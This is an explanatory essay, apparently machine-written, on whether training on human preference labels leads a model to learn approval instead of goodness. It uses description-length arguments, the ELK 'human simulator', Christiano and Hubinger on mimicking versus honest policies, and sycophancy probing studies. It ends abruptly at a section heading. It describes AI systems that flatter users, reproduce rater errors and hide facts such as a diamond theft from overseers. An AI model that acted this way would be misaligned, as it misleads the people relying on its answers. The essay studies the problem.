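# How many systematic rater errors make a model learn approval instead of goodness

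## Preference data, rater errors and the two candidate targets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Raters compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can often tell a better answer from a worse one. Raters also make mistakes, so a model trained on their choices may learn either to give good answers or to give answers that raters approve of.

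A rater might compare two responses to a question about the capital of Vanuatu: "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" and "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". The capital is Port Vila, but a rater who does not know this and does not look it up may well choose the first response because it sounds more confident. The dataset then records Luganville as the winner. The *goodness target* is the aim of producing the response that is in fact better, as well-informed people would judge it, and it predicts that Port Vila wins. The *approval target* is the aim of producing the response that the raters will prefer, their mistakes included, and it predicts that Luganville wins. A comparison for which the two targets predict different winners is a *disagreement case*. When they predict the same winner, the label gives a learner no reason to favour either target.

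*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studied how people react to confident and hesitant wording. Participants saw hard questions about capitals and only the opening words of an AI's answer. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened confidently, and chose to look the matter up about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. In another round, which included confident wrong answers, participants relied on the wrong ones 73% of the time. Relying on an answer is not quite the same as rating it above another, but *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found a similar effect in ratings. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than experts did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses.

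### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how a rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks a preference, often on a scale. Some early projects used eight-point scales, which have no midpoint for a tie. Training usually keeps only which response the rater preferred and discards how strongly. "Chosen" therefore means only that a response was rated better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. Many teams now use a strong language model as the rater, and these models have their own biases, including one towards long answers.

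To turn these choices into a training signal, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. A *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to assign the scores. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

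*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes what this assumes about raters. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is drawn at random each time from a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, so the biases favour either response equally often.

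The last assumption fails when raters share a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Port Vila response is better by one point, but raters' shared dislike of hedging lowers their view of it by three. They then choose as if it were worse by two points, so only 12% choose it, compared with 73% under the true utilities. With enough of these labels, a reward model learns a gap of minus two, which best predicts the labels. More labels of the same kind only make that estimate more precise.

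In the next stage, developers train the language model itself, called the *policy*. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score, and it may then produce responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

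Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives skip the separate reward model. Lambert derives DPO from the same objective. For any reward function, one policy best balances reward against the penalty, and this relation can be inverted to calculate the reward from the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving a response and the starting model's probability of giving it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when responses to that prompt are compared. With this reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy itself predicts the raters' choices.

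In the standard pipeline, the reward model fits the preference data, and the policy receives only the reward model's scores. In DPO, the policy fits the data directly. Below, "the learner" means whichever network fits the labels. A reward model that has learned the approval target will reward a policy for pleasing raters, but that doesn't settle whether the policy will come to aim at pleasing them.

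Current reward models favour confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard benchmark, by adding an expression of doubt to the start of some answers. All five preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. The test does not show whether this preference came from the raters. A reward model could also learn it from accurate labels if the confident answers in its data were usually right.

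*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the same distinction for length. Raters may prefer informative answers, which happen to be long, or they may prefer length itself. Only the second preference is a rater error. In the first case, the raters are right and the reward model has wrongly learned to favor length.

### Random errors, systematic errors and tastes

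*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the usual definitions of random and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes the labels in no particular direction, while systematic error departs from the intended judgement in a consistent and predictable way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that collecting more labels averages out independent effects centred on the true preference, but not a persistent shift in one direction, which enters the reward model even if every rater works independently of the others.

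For the choice between the two targets, a rater error counts as predictable only if the model can predict it from its training data, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. The data seldom show who the rater was or what condition they were in. Suppose tired raters pick whichever response is on the left. If the dataset does not record the layout, nothing in the text predicts these errors, so they are random to the model even if someone watching the raters would see a pattern. If tired raters instead favour quick reassurance, the model can predict the errors because the reassurance is in the text, even though the tiredness is not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect an error of this second kind, a shift in what raters reward when they work under sustained strain, but so far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

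The learner's knowledge of the world also matters. A small model that hasn't learned the capital of Vanuatu cannot identify the Luganville label as a mistake. Given its information, the confident response is probably the better one, so both targets predict that it wins and the comparison is not a disagreement case. The same comparison is a disagreement case for a model that has learned the capital, so a dataset can contain more of these cases for a capable learner than for a weak one.

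The two targets make different predictions only when the learner can pick out comparisons on which raters are more likely to be wrong than right. A predictable error rate is not enough. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that noise in preference data typically depends on the prompt, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. But suppose raters get 40% of hard geography questions wrong and nothing indicates which 40%. The better answer is still preferred more often than not, so both targets predict that it will be preferred.

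Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but seems too verbose to another. A rough test is whether raters would still disagree if they knew everything relevant. The person who chose Luganville would switch after checking an atlas, but the person who likes short answers would keep preferring them. When well-informed raters would still disagree, neither response is better for everybody, and the split is neither a random nor a systematic error. A learner may still benefit from predicting the split, for example by learning that most raters in the pool like detail, but that doesn't mean it has learned approval instead of goodness.

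These are hard to tell apart in real labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels on value-laden questions record no preference. People answer because the form requires an answer, or they make one up from whatever is in front of them. On their account, genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time and when the question is reworded, predict what people actually choose, and fit with related attitudes.

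Such checks separate taste from random error reasonably well, but they separate taste from systematic error much less well, because a rater who always falls for a confident tone is perfectly consistent. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who steadily reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a consistency check while judging something other than what the question intended. Establishing a systematic error requires some independent way of knowing the right answer.

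### Prior, likelihood and description length

In the Bayesian picture, a learner settles on goodness or approval by comparing two hypotheses about where the labels came from. As a simpler case, suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and there is about one weighted coin for every thousand fair ones. Those odds, fixed before the first toss, are the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed tosses. Each head is one and a half times as probable if the coin is weighted, and each tail is half as probable.

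After 20 tosses with 15 heads, the likelihoods favour the weighted coin by about 14 to 1, but with a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it, the coin is still very probably fair. After 53 tosses with 40 heads, the likelihoods favour the weighted coin by about 1,350 to 1, so the coin is now slightly more likely to be weighted than fair.

We can do the same calculation in bits. A hypothesis that gives an event probability p needs −log₂ p bits to record it, so less probable events need more bits. The fair-coin hypothesis needs one bit for every toss, or 53 in all. The weighted-coin hypothesis needs about 0.4 bits for a head and 2 for a tail, or about 42.6 in all. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the weighted coin add about 10 bits, as though that hypothesis took 10 more bits to specify. Its total is then about 52.6 bits, which is lower than the fair coin's 53, so the weighted coin is slightly favoured.

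*Description length* generalises this way of counting. It is the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis in a given language or to a given learner, and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability. The best hypothesis minimises the number of bits needed to specify it plus the number needed to encode the data given that hypothesis. The second number measures *fit*. For preference data, its average per label is the cross-entropy loss, in base-two logarithms, that developers minimise when they train a reward model.

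If the goodness target is simpler to specify than the approval target, it has the higher prior, like the fair coin. How much simpler it is (the *prior gap*, Δ) needs a separate argument. The approval target fits the data better because it predicts the systematic errors that the goodness target must treat as noise. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to all the data, only their priors distinguish them.

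### Yudkowsky's claim and Wentworth's version of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known statement that human ratings point a learner towards approval. It is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The explanation that best predicts their answers therefore includes the errors, and a learner that closely fits the answers acquires an inaccurate picture of what people want. Yudkowsky added that a system which perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them.

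If rater errors are predictable, the approval target fits the labels better than the goodness target does, and if they are compactly describable, specifying that target takes little extra information. Yudkowsky asserted that the errors have both properties but quantified neither. The approval target predicts the labels at least as well as the goodness target almost by definition, but whether a learner adopts it also depends on how much extra information it takes to specify.

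In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 conversation, Eli Tyre asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth to explain the item on the list. Tyre understood that a reward model would inherit the raters' biases, but not why a model slightly off in a known direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth replied that the word "bias" gives the wrong impression, because in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want.

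Wentworth also distinguished two meanings of "learning a concept". An AI may organise some of its thinking around a concept of human happiness, which Wentworth expected to happen even without labels, and its planning may also aim at that concept. Wentworth expected the planning to aim instead at the AI's concept of the rating process, because wherever happiness and ratings differ in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. Item 20 does not by itself establish this. As Wentworth noted, it concerns what follows if a system optimises hard for ratings, and it is compatible with a training run that happens to instil the intended concept.

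Tyre was not fully persuaded, suggesting that "don't hurt the humans" may take hold first because it is a much easier idea to arrive at early in training than a detailed model of the raters. But Tyre also considered the extreme case, in which every piece of feedback is either neutral or Bayesian evidence for the rating process over the plain reading. Enough of this evidence would outweigh any early advantage the plain reading had.

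Near the end, Tyre asked whether the problem would go away if the raters were omniscient. Wentworth answered that it mostly would, but that if happy humans and ratings that indicate happy humans go together in every training example, the data can't determine which of them the AI ends up wanting. Other factors, such as a prior that favours simplicity, would then matter. Without omniscience, he said, the two no longer match perfectly, and "the selection pressure will favor the ratings over the happy humans".

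In the coin analogy, labels from perfect raters don't favour either target, so the prior decides between them, while rater errors are evidence for the approval target. A single error, such as the Luganville label, makes the raters imperfect, but it may be too little evidence to change which target is favoured, just as one head does not overturn odds of a thousand to one. Tyre asked how far other factors could make up for what the raters do not know, and the conversation turned to tools for reading an AI's knowledge directly. If the goodness target starts out ahead because it is simpler, how many errors does it take for the approval target to overtake it?

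## How much more the approval target costs to describe

Whether the goodness target really starts out ahead depends on the sign of the prior gap:

Δ = L(approval) − L(goodness)

where L is description length. If Δ is positive, goodness has a head start. If it is negative, approval does.

People usually expect Δ to be positive because approval looks like goodness with something added. To predict which answer is better, a learner needs only the fact that Port Vila is the capital, but to predict the Luganville label, it also needs the facts that many raters don't know this and that raters trust confident wording.

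But a learner could also start from the raters and work out goodness from them, for example as what they would choose if they knew more. A description of both targets can begin with either one, and the shortest description of the pair has the same length, up to a small correction, whichever comes first:

L(goodness) + L(approval given goodness) = L(approval) + L(goodness given approval)

Rearranging gives

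Δ = L(approval given goodness) − L(goodness given approval)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing goodness takes 5,000 bits and describing the raters' mistakes takes another 3,000, so describing goodness and approval together takes 8,000. If a learner that already had a model of the raters would need 1,500 bits to correct their mistakes, then approval alone takes 6,500 bits, which is 1,500 more than goodness, so Δ is 1,500. If the correction would need 4,000 bits, approval alone takes 4,000 and Δ is −1,000. Counting up the raters' mistakes therefore gives only an upper limit on Δ, which also depends on how hard it is to get from a model of the raters back to goodness.

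### The gap depends on the learner

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The standard measure in computer science is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that one could choose a language in which a favoured hypothesis has the program "0" and all its rivals have extremely long ones. Lengths in two languages differ by at most the number of bits one language needs to describe the other, a constant that can be arbitrarily large. If it is 5,000 bits, Δ can differ by up to 10,000 bits between the two languages, which is enough to change its sign. The constant would stop mattering with unlimited data, but preference datasets are finite.

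For a real learner, the language is whatever the learner finds easy to represent, which depends on what it already knows. Suppose a dataset consists entirely of questions about the capitals of 195 countries, and each capital takes 10 bits to record. The raters know 60 capitals and pick the more confident answer for the other countries. A learner that starts from nothing needs 1,950 bits for the goodness target. For the approval target, it needs 600 bits for the 60 capitals, about 170 bits to specify which countries they belong to, and perhaps 50 bits for the rule about confidence. That is 820 bits, 1,130 fewer than for the goodness target, because the raters know only 60 of the capitals.

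Now suppose the learner is a pretrained model that knows every capital. The goodness target costs it almost nothing, while the approval target still costs the 220 bits that describe the raters' ignorance and their trust in confidence. The targets haven't changed, but Δ has gone from −1,130 to +220. (It would be somewhat less than 220 if the raters knew the capitals of famous countries, since the model could guess which those are.)

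Developers normally build reward models from pretrained language models, so the calculation for a learner that starts from nothing doesn't apply to them directly. But pretraining text includes a great deal about people as well as geography, so a pretrained model may start with nearly as accurate information about the raters as about geography.

### Goodness as a concept the model already has

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* argued that pretraining may make human values easy to specify. The argument starts with a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about trees, but nobody could point to a tree in it without first working out which molecules make one up. By contrast, in many neural networks trained only for prediction, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees.

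Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant far away from it and drops details such as the exact positions of its molecules. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it uses such summaries. Wentworth thought that human values are probably part of the natural abstraction "human", roughly as branching patterns are part of "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning a simple way to read them off the network's internal activity.

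If he is right, a learner can adopt the goodness target without building it, but the same seems true of much of the approval target. What people like, applaud and fall for affects an enormous amount of text, so representing it helps a network predict text. Hardly anything on the internet, however, depends on what a contractor's instructions to its raters said, or on which subjects those raters were too rushed to check. Pretraining therefore probably supplies a general idea of human approval, and the model has to learn the particulars of the rater pool from the labels.

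*Alignment By Default* also says that having the concept is easier than pointing the system at it. Even assuming the simple embedding exists, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would produce an aligned system this way, partly because the labels would need to be the right quality.

### Reusing a model of people

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and founded the Alignment Research Center, was worried that approval might be the simpler target to describe. In 2021 he considered an AI that learns to answer questions by training on human answers. It might learn the *intended policy*, which is to answer honestly, or the *instrumental policy*, which is to give whatever answer the people producing the training data would give. If the AI already has to predict people to do its work, it can reuse that machinery for the instrumental policy. It may need new machinery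 for the intended policy, to turn its own thoughts into human language.

Evan Hubinger worked on the problem with Christiano and wrote it up more formally in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The honest and mimicking policies contain the same world model and the same procedure for drawing conclusions from it, so these parts add the same length to both descriptions. The policies differ only in the last step. An honest model translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back. A mimicking model treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what its world model predicts a human would reply. The honest model therefore needs a full mapping between its internal language and English, while the mimicking model mostly needs a way to locate the predicted reply.

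On its face, mimicry has the shorter description. But a world model that includes humans already contains a lot of information about how they use language, and the honest translator might be able to reuse it. Hubinger's answer to whether this would save all the extra bits was "Maybe", with a lean towards yes, and he gave two cases in which it might not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, no simple operation will extract the meaning of English from it. If it has a higher-level account of how people reason in English, that account includes their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse the account is to copy the mistakes too, which makes the "honest" translator behave just like the mimic.

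Christiano proposed a change to training that would let honesty "pay for itself". The network has two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the human answer. Part of its world model is missing at first, including the facts about how humans answer questions. The learner then fills in the missing part, using only models of humans that make the two outputs agree on the training questions.

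Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world model takes a billion bits, the honest output 6,000 and the predictive output 500. In ordinary training, the honest policy takes 1,000,006,000 bits and the instrumental policy 1,000,000,500, so the honest policy takes 5,500 more. The two-output network needs both outputs, which add 6,500 bits to the world model. But if only one in 2^6,000 possible models of humans uses language correctly, then requiring the outputs to agree determines 6,000 bits of the human model, and the learner doesn't have to specify them separately. The total falls to 1,000,000,500 bits, the same as for the instrumental policy.

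At best, this produces a tie between the honest model and the mimicking one, so something else would have to favour honesty, such as accurate labels on questions that ordinary raters get wrong. Hubinger also showed that a mimicking model could use the same rule to save bits by imposing some other condition on its world model, such as logical consistency. A revised version required agreement only on questions the human could understand. The learner could satisfy this rule by filling the gap with a human who understands nothing, which Hubinger thought was "basically fatal" to the approach. Developers do not train current reward models this way, so nothing guarantees that the extra bits needed for honesty are recovered.

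### Translation can grow while the human stays the same size

The 2021 posts led to a report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a more general argument that approval could be simpler to describe. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

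The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The two reporters correspond fairly closely to the goodness and approval targets, respectively, at least for questions of fact. Christiano and colleagues observe that if people make any mistakes in the training data, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. They then mostly set such mistakes aside and ask which reporter training would find if all the answers were correct, which amounts to asking about the sign of Δ.

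The direct translator may keep getting longer as developers build larger predictors, because its size depends on the predictor. The human simulator's size depends on the human, so it stays the same. This difference could outweigh the direct translator's apparent advantage in simplicity, which is that it only has to specify how each concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a human, including all the relationships between the human's concepts.

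Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. A predictor that represents the room as solid objects needs a fairly short translation. One that represents it as molecules needs a longer translation, and one that uses atoms or quantum fields needs a longer one still. At some point, simulating the human is simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is not very realistic and that the translation can't keep getting longer forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. They think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

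They considered penalising computation as well as complexity. A human simulator has to work out what the human would infer, whereas a direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. This penalty seemed more promising to them, but it fails if the human's reasoning is easy enough to reproduce on the training questions.

This shows that Δ could be negative, but it is little evidence of how likely that is. The report uses a worst-case method, in which a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible situation that defeats it. The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for solutions in early 2022 and, according to its *ELK prize results*, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Several counterexamples to these proposals assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. For example, some entrants suggested detecting a human simulator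 by its resemblance to other models that predict people. Scrambling the simulator's workings could hide the resemblance, and if simulation is much simpler than translation to begin with, the scrambled version is still simpler than translation. The contest did not test whether simulation is simpler to begin with.

A language model learns from text written by people, mostly in terms of human concepts, so the translation of what it knows may be short. But as models learn more that raters don't know, perhaps in less familiar terms, the translation could get longer and Δ could fall. A more capable model also recognises more disagreement cases, as with the capital of Vanuatu. Both effects would favour approval.

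### Getting from behaviour back to values

Suppose a learner can predict every choice the raters would make. L(goodness given approval) is how much more information it needs to work out what they actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about something very close to this quantity.

They represent a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and limitations and turns what they want into what they do. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, π = p(R), a complete rule for how the person acts in every situation. The learner knows π exactly, so observing more behaviour cannot help it find the right p and R.

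Many pairs fit the same behaviour. The rater who chose Luganville might want true answers but put too much trust in confident ones. But there are other pairs that predict exactly the same choices:

- The rater wants nothing at all, and simply follows a rule that happens to produce these choices.
- The rater wants to make exactly these choices, and is perfectly rational about it.
- The rater wants *false* answers, and is so bad at getting them that they usually choose true ones.

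Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Any pair that fits can be run to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The pairs for the rater who wants nothing and the rater who wants exactly these choices each consist of π plus a few short instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The pair for the rater who wants false answers is the reasonable pair with R replaced by −R and a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. These two changes leave the behaviour the same and add little to the description, so the two pairs are almost equally simple. The result holds for any language in which these operations are short.

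They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. To specify it, a learner would have to determine which parts of behaviour are mistakes, and observing behaviour isn't enough to do that. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

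This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, because human behaviour is very complex too. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, since they are built from the behaviour it generates. The argument may also prove too much. We could describe the history of the universe as initial conditions plus laws of physics, or as empty initial conditions plus a "law" that lists everything that happens. If that second description doesn't stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws, it isn't obvious why the odd pairs should stop us from using it to find preferences. One answer is that predicting what happens doesn't require the right division between laws and initial conditions, but satisfying someone's preferences does require the right division between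 wants and mistakes. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong draws a similar distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them and doing so to give them what they want.

The approval target only requires predicting the raters. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a learner that models the raters perfectly still needs more information to specify the goodness target, which makes Δ smaller. However, their examples also make the approval target longer to describe. An irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a learner that predicts people's choices has to record the difference. So the theorem doesn't determine the sign of Δ.

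The length of the description also depends on the learner and the error it has to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A pretrained model may have absorbed these assumptions from human writing, and could then use them with little added description. It hardly needs them to correct the Luganville error, because an atlas is enough. The correction is likely to need a long description when people disagree about whether the raters made a mistake at all.

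### Two pointers into the same model

If a model has already learned both concepts in pretraining, the description only has to specify which one to use. Suppose the model has 16 million internal features, each a pattern of activity that represents some concept. Selecting one of 16 million equally likely features takes log₂ 16,000,000 bits, or about 24. If "the better response" and "the response raters will prefer" are both among the features, each takes about 24 bits to select, so Δ is zero however complicated either concept is.

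A chatbot may well be in this position. To predict how a user will reply, it has to track both what is true and what the user believes. Comparing an answer with the user's beliefs is then about as complex as comparing it with the truth.

Small differences could still move Δ either way. If the model has a feature for goodness but to represent approval must combine it with a feature for what raters overlook, approval takes 48 bits to describe and Δ is 24. If it has a single feature for how people will react but needs two to represent well-informed judgement, Δ is −24. If the learner gives one feature sixteen times the other's probability of being relevant, perhaps because it uses that feature more often, the pointer to it is 4 bits shorter.

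A learner without a list of features would have to specify a direction in the model's activity, which takes many more bits. If a layer has 4,096 activations and the weight on each takes 4 bits, a direction takes 16,384 bits. But both targets would need about the same number of bits, so most of this would cancel out of Δ.

The best evidence on whether real models contain both concepts comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule was to accept a sum as true if it was the correct total with its first digit increased by one. They did this with eight base models and twelve datasets, producing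 96 "quirky" models.

Mallen and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on prompts containing Alice. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either one. When they applied the probes to prompts containing Bob, where the two differ, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, measured by how well the probe ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on harder ones with Bob.

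This is a small version of the choice between goodness and approval. A learner was given data that fitted two concepts equally well and usually found the truth, which suggests that truth was at least as easy for it to pick out. But the alternative was the model's own next answer, produced by one simple rule, rather than a rater's judgement. The models had also trained on correct answers whenever Alice appeared, so keeping the truth available was useful in training. The result was less predictable in later layers, so even within one model, which concept is easier to pick out may depend on the layer probed.

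*Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work by other researchers, who found that a weighted sum of a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones. Studies of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, suggest that models also represent what the user thinks. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another, carry the user's stated opinion. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The model therefore seems to represent the user's opinion and the facts at least partly separately.

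Models also represent how far the two conflict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activity at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning to predict how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one suggested by the user. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in an eight-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model. In one of the models, however, classifiers given only the words spotted sycophantic sentences better than probes of the model's activity did, so those probes may have picked up little beyond the wording. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined cases in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it after the user disagrees, and found that the attention heads involved attended to the user's disagreement.

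Pleasing people may not be a single concept, however. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained some probes to detect when a model gives in on a matter of fact and others to detect when it adopts a user's opinion. Each kind scored above 0.9 on its own type of case, where 0.5 is chance. The probes also worked well on the other type in Google's Gemma model, but in Meta's Llama model the fact probe scored only 0.61 on opinions and the opinion probe scored 0.70 on facts. One pointer might be enough to describe approval in Gemma, while Llama might need two or more, which would add a few dozen bits to the description.

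These studies all concern the user in the conversation. A rater is someone outside it, who may prefer an answer that contradicts the user. Representing what this user has just said is also much simpler than representing what raters generally fail to notice. Chen and colleagues found that even a challenge with no content, such as "Are you sure?", works through different attention heads from a stated opinion. So current models contain some of what they need for both targets, but nobody has shown that they already contain a concept of "what the raters will prefer", or of goodness in general as opposed to factual truth.

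### Three values for the gap

Nobody appears to have measured Δ for any model. A researcher could try by having the same comparisons labeled twice, once by ordinary raters and once by experts with time to check, and training one copy of a pretrained model on each set of labels. For each new label, the researcher would record how many bits the model needed to encode it before training on it, then subtract the bits that even a fully trained model would need. The sum of these differences is roughly the number of bits needed to learn the target. The difference between the two copies' sums would estimate Δ for that model and training method.

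Without such a measurement, it is more useful to consider a range.

The approval target takes 25 more bits to describe than the goodness target. The model already has a feature for goodness and another for what raters tend to miss, so the approval target adds only a 24-bit pointer to the second feature and one bit to specify whether that feature counts for or against a response. Even this small gap makes the goodness target about 34 million times as probable as the approval target before the model sees any labels.

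If the model has learned about people in general but not about these raters, the approval target takes about 1,000 more bits to describe than goodness does. The model still has to learn perhaps 40 facts about the raters at 25 bits each, such as which subjects they can't check and how they interpret their instructions.

The approval target would take **100,000 bits** more to describe than goodness if the model had a concept of goodness but almost no knowledge of human error, and had to build a model of the raters from the labels. This is 12.5 kilobytes, or about 2,000 words of plain text. That seems too much for a current language model, which has read far more than 2,000 words about the mistakes people make. A small network trained only on ratings might need that many bits to model the raters, but it would also have to build the concept of goodness, which would reduce the gap.

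For a pretrained language model, the probing results make a gap (Δ) of 25 to 1,000 bits more plausible than one of 100,000, but they are also compatible with a gap of zero or less. If Δ is zero, goodness starts with no advantage, and approval moves ahead at the first disagreement case where the label follows the raters' mistake. If Δ is negative, as it could be for a model whose concepts have become hard to translate into human ones, approval is ahead before the raters make any errors. Removing mistakes from the dataset would not change that, because a label on which both targets agree is not evidence for either. Developers would have to add comparisons that ordinary raters would get wrong and label them correctly.

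## How many systematic errors make up the difference

If Δ is positive, the goodness target starts with an advantage, and the raters' systematic errors reduce it. To count how many errors it takes to eliminate that advantage, we can treat the description of the labels as a message, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do in *Does Compression Imply Generalization*. Alice and Bob both have the prompts and the pairs of responses, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a hypothesis that predicts the labels, followed by corrections for the labels it gets wrong.

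The approval target makes the hypothesis Δ bits longer but requires fewer corrections. Alice has to correct the Luganville label if she sends the goodness target, but not if she sends the approval target, because Bob then already expects that label.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a dataset contains N comparisons, and raters make random errors at the same rate, r, in all of them. In a fraction s of the comparisons, called the disagreement cases, raters also share a systematic error, so they all choose the worse response except when they make a random error.

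The approval target predicts the systematic errors, so it is wrong only about the random ones, at rate r. The goodness target is also wrong at rate r in ordinary comparisons. In disagreement cases it is wrong at rate 1 − r, because it is right only when a random error happens to cancel the systematic one, as when a rater means to click on Luganville and hits Port Vila. Its overall error rate is

q = (1 − s)r + s(1 − r) = r + s(1 − 2r)

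*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy preferences, derives the same expression for the effect of flipping labels at random. Nothing in the goodness target predicts where the raters' shared mistakes fall, so those mistakes raise its error rate exactly as random flips would.

The cost of the corrections depends on the error rate. If a share p of predictions are wrong, recording which ones takes on average

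h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per label. This is the *binary entropy*. It is zero if the predictions are never wrong, 0.81 if a quarter of them are wrong, and 1 if half of them are, in which case the predictions are no help at all. The corrections take N·h(r) bits with the approval target and N·h(q) bits with the goodness target, so approval wins when

N[h(q) − h(r)] > Δ

(Alice also has to tell Bob the error rate, but this takes about the same number of bits for either target.)

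For example, if 2% of 100,000 comparisons are disagreement cases and the random error rate is 25%, the approval target mispredicts 25,000 labels, and correcting them takes about 81,130 bits. The goodness target mispredicts 24,500 of the 98,000 ordinary labels and 1,500 of the 2,000 labels in disagreement cases, for a total of 26,000, and correcting them takes about 82,670 bits. The approval target saves about 1,550 bits, so it wins if Δ is 1,000 and loses if Δ is 100,000.

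Approval predicts 75% of the 100,000 labels and goodness predicts 74%. Across this many labels, that small difference in accuracy is overwhelming evidence for approval. When Δ is 1,000, approval is about 550 bits ahead, which means odds of 2⁵⁵⁰ to 1 in its favour.

### What one disagreement case is worth

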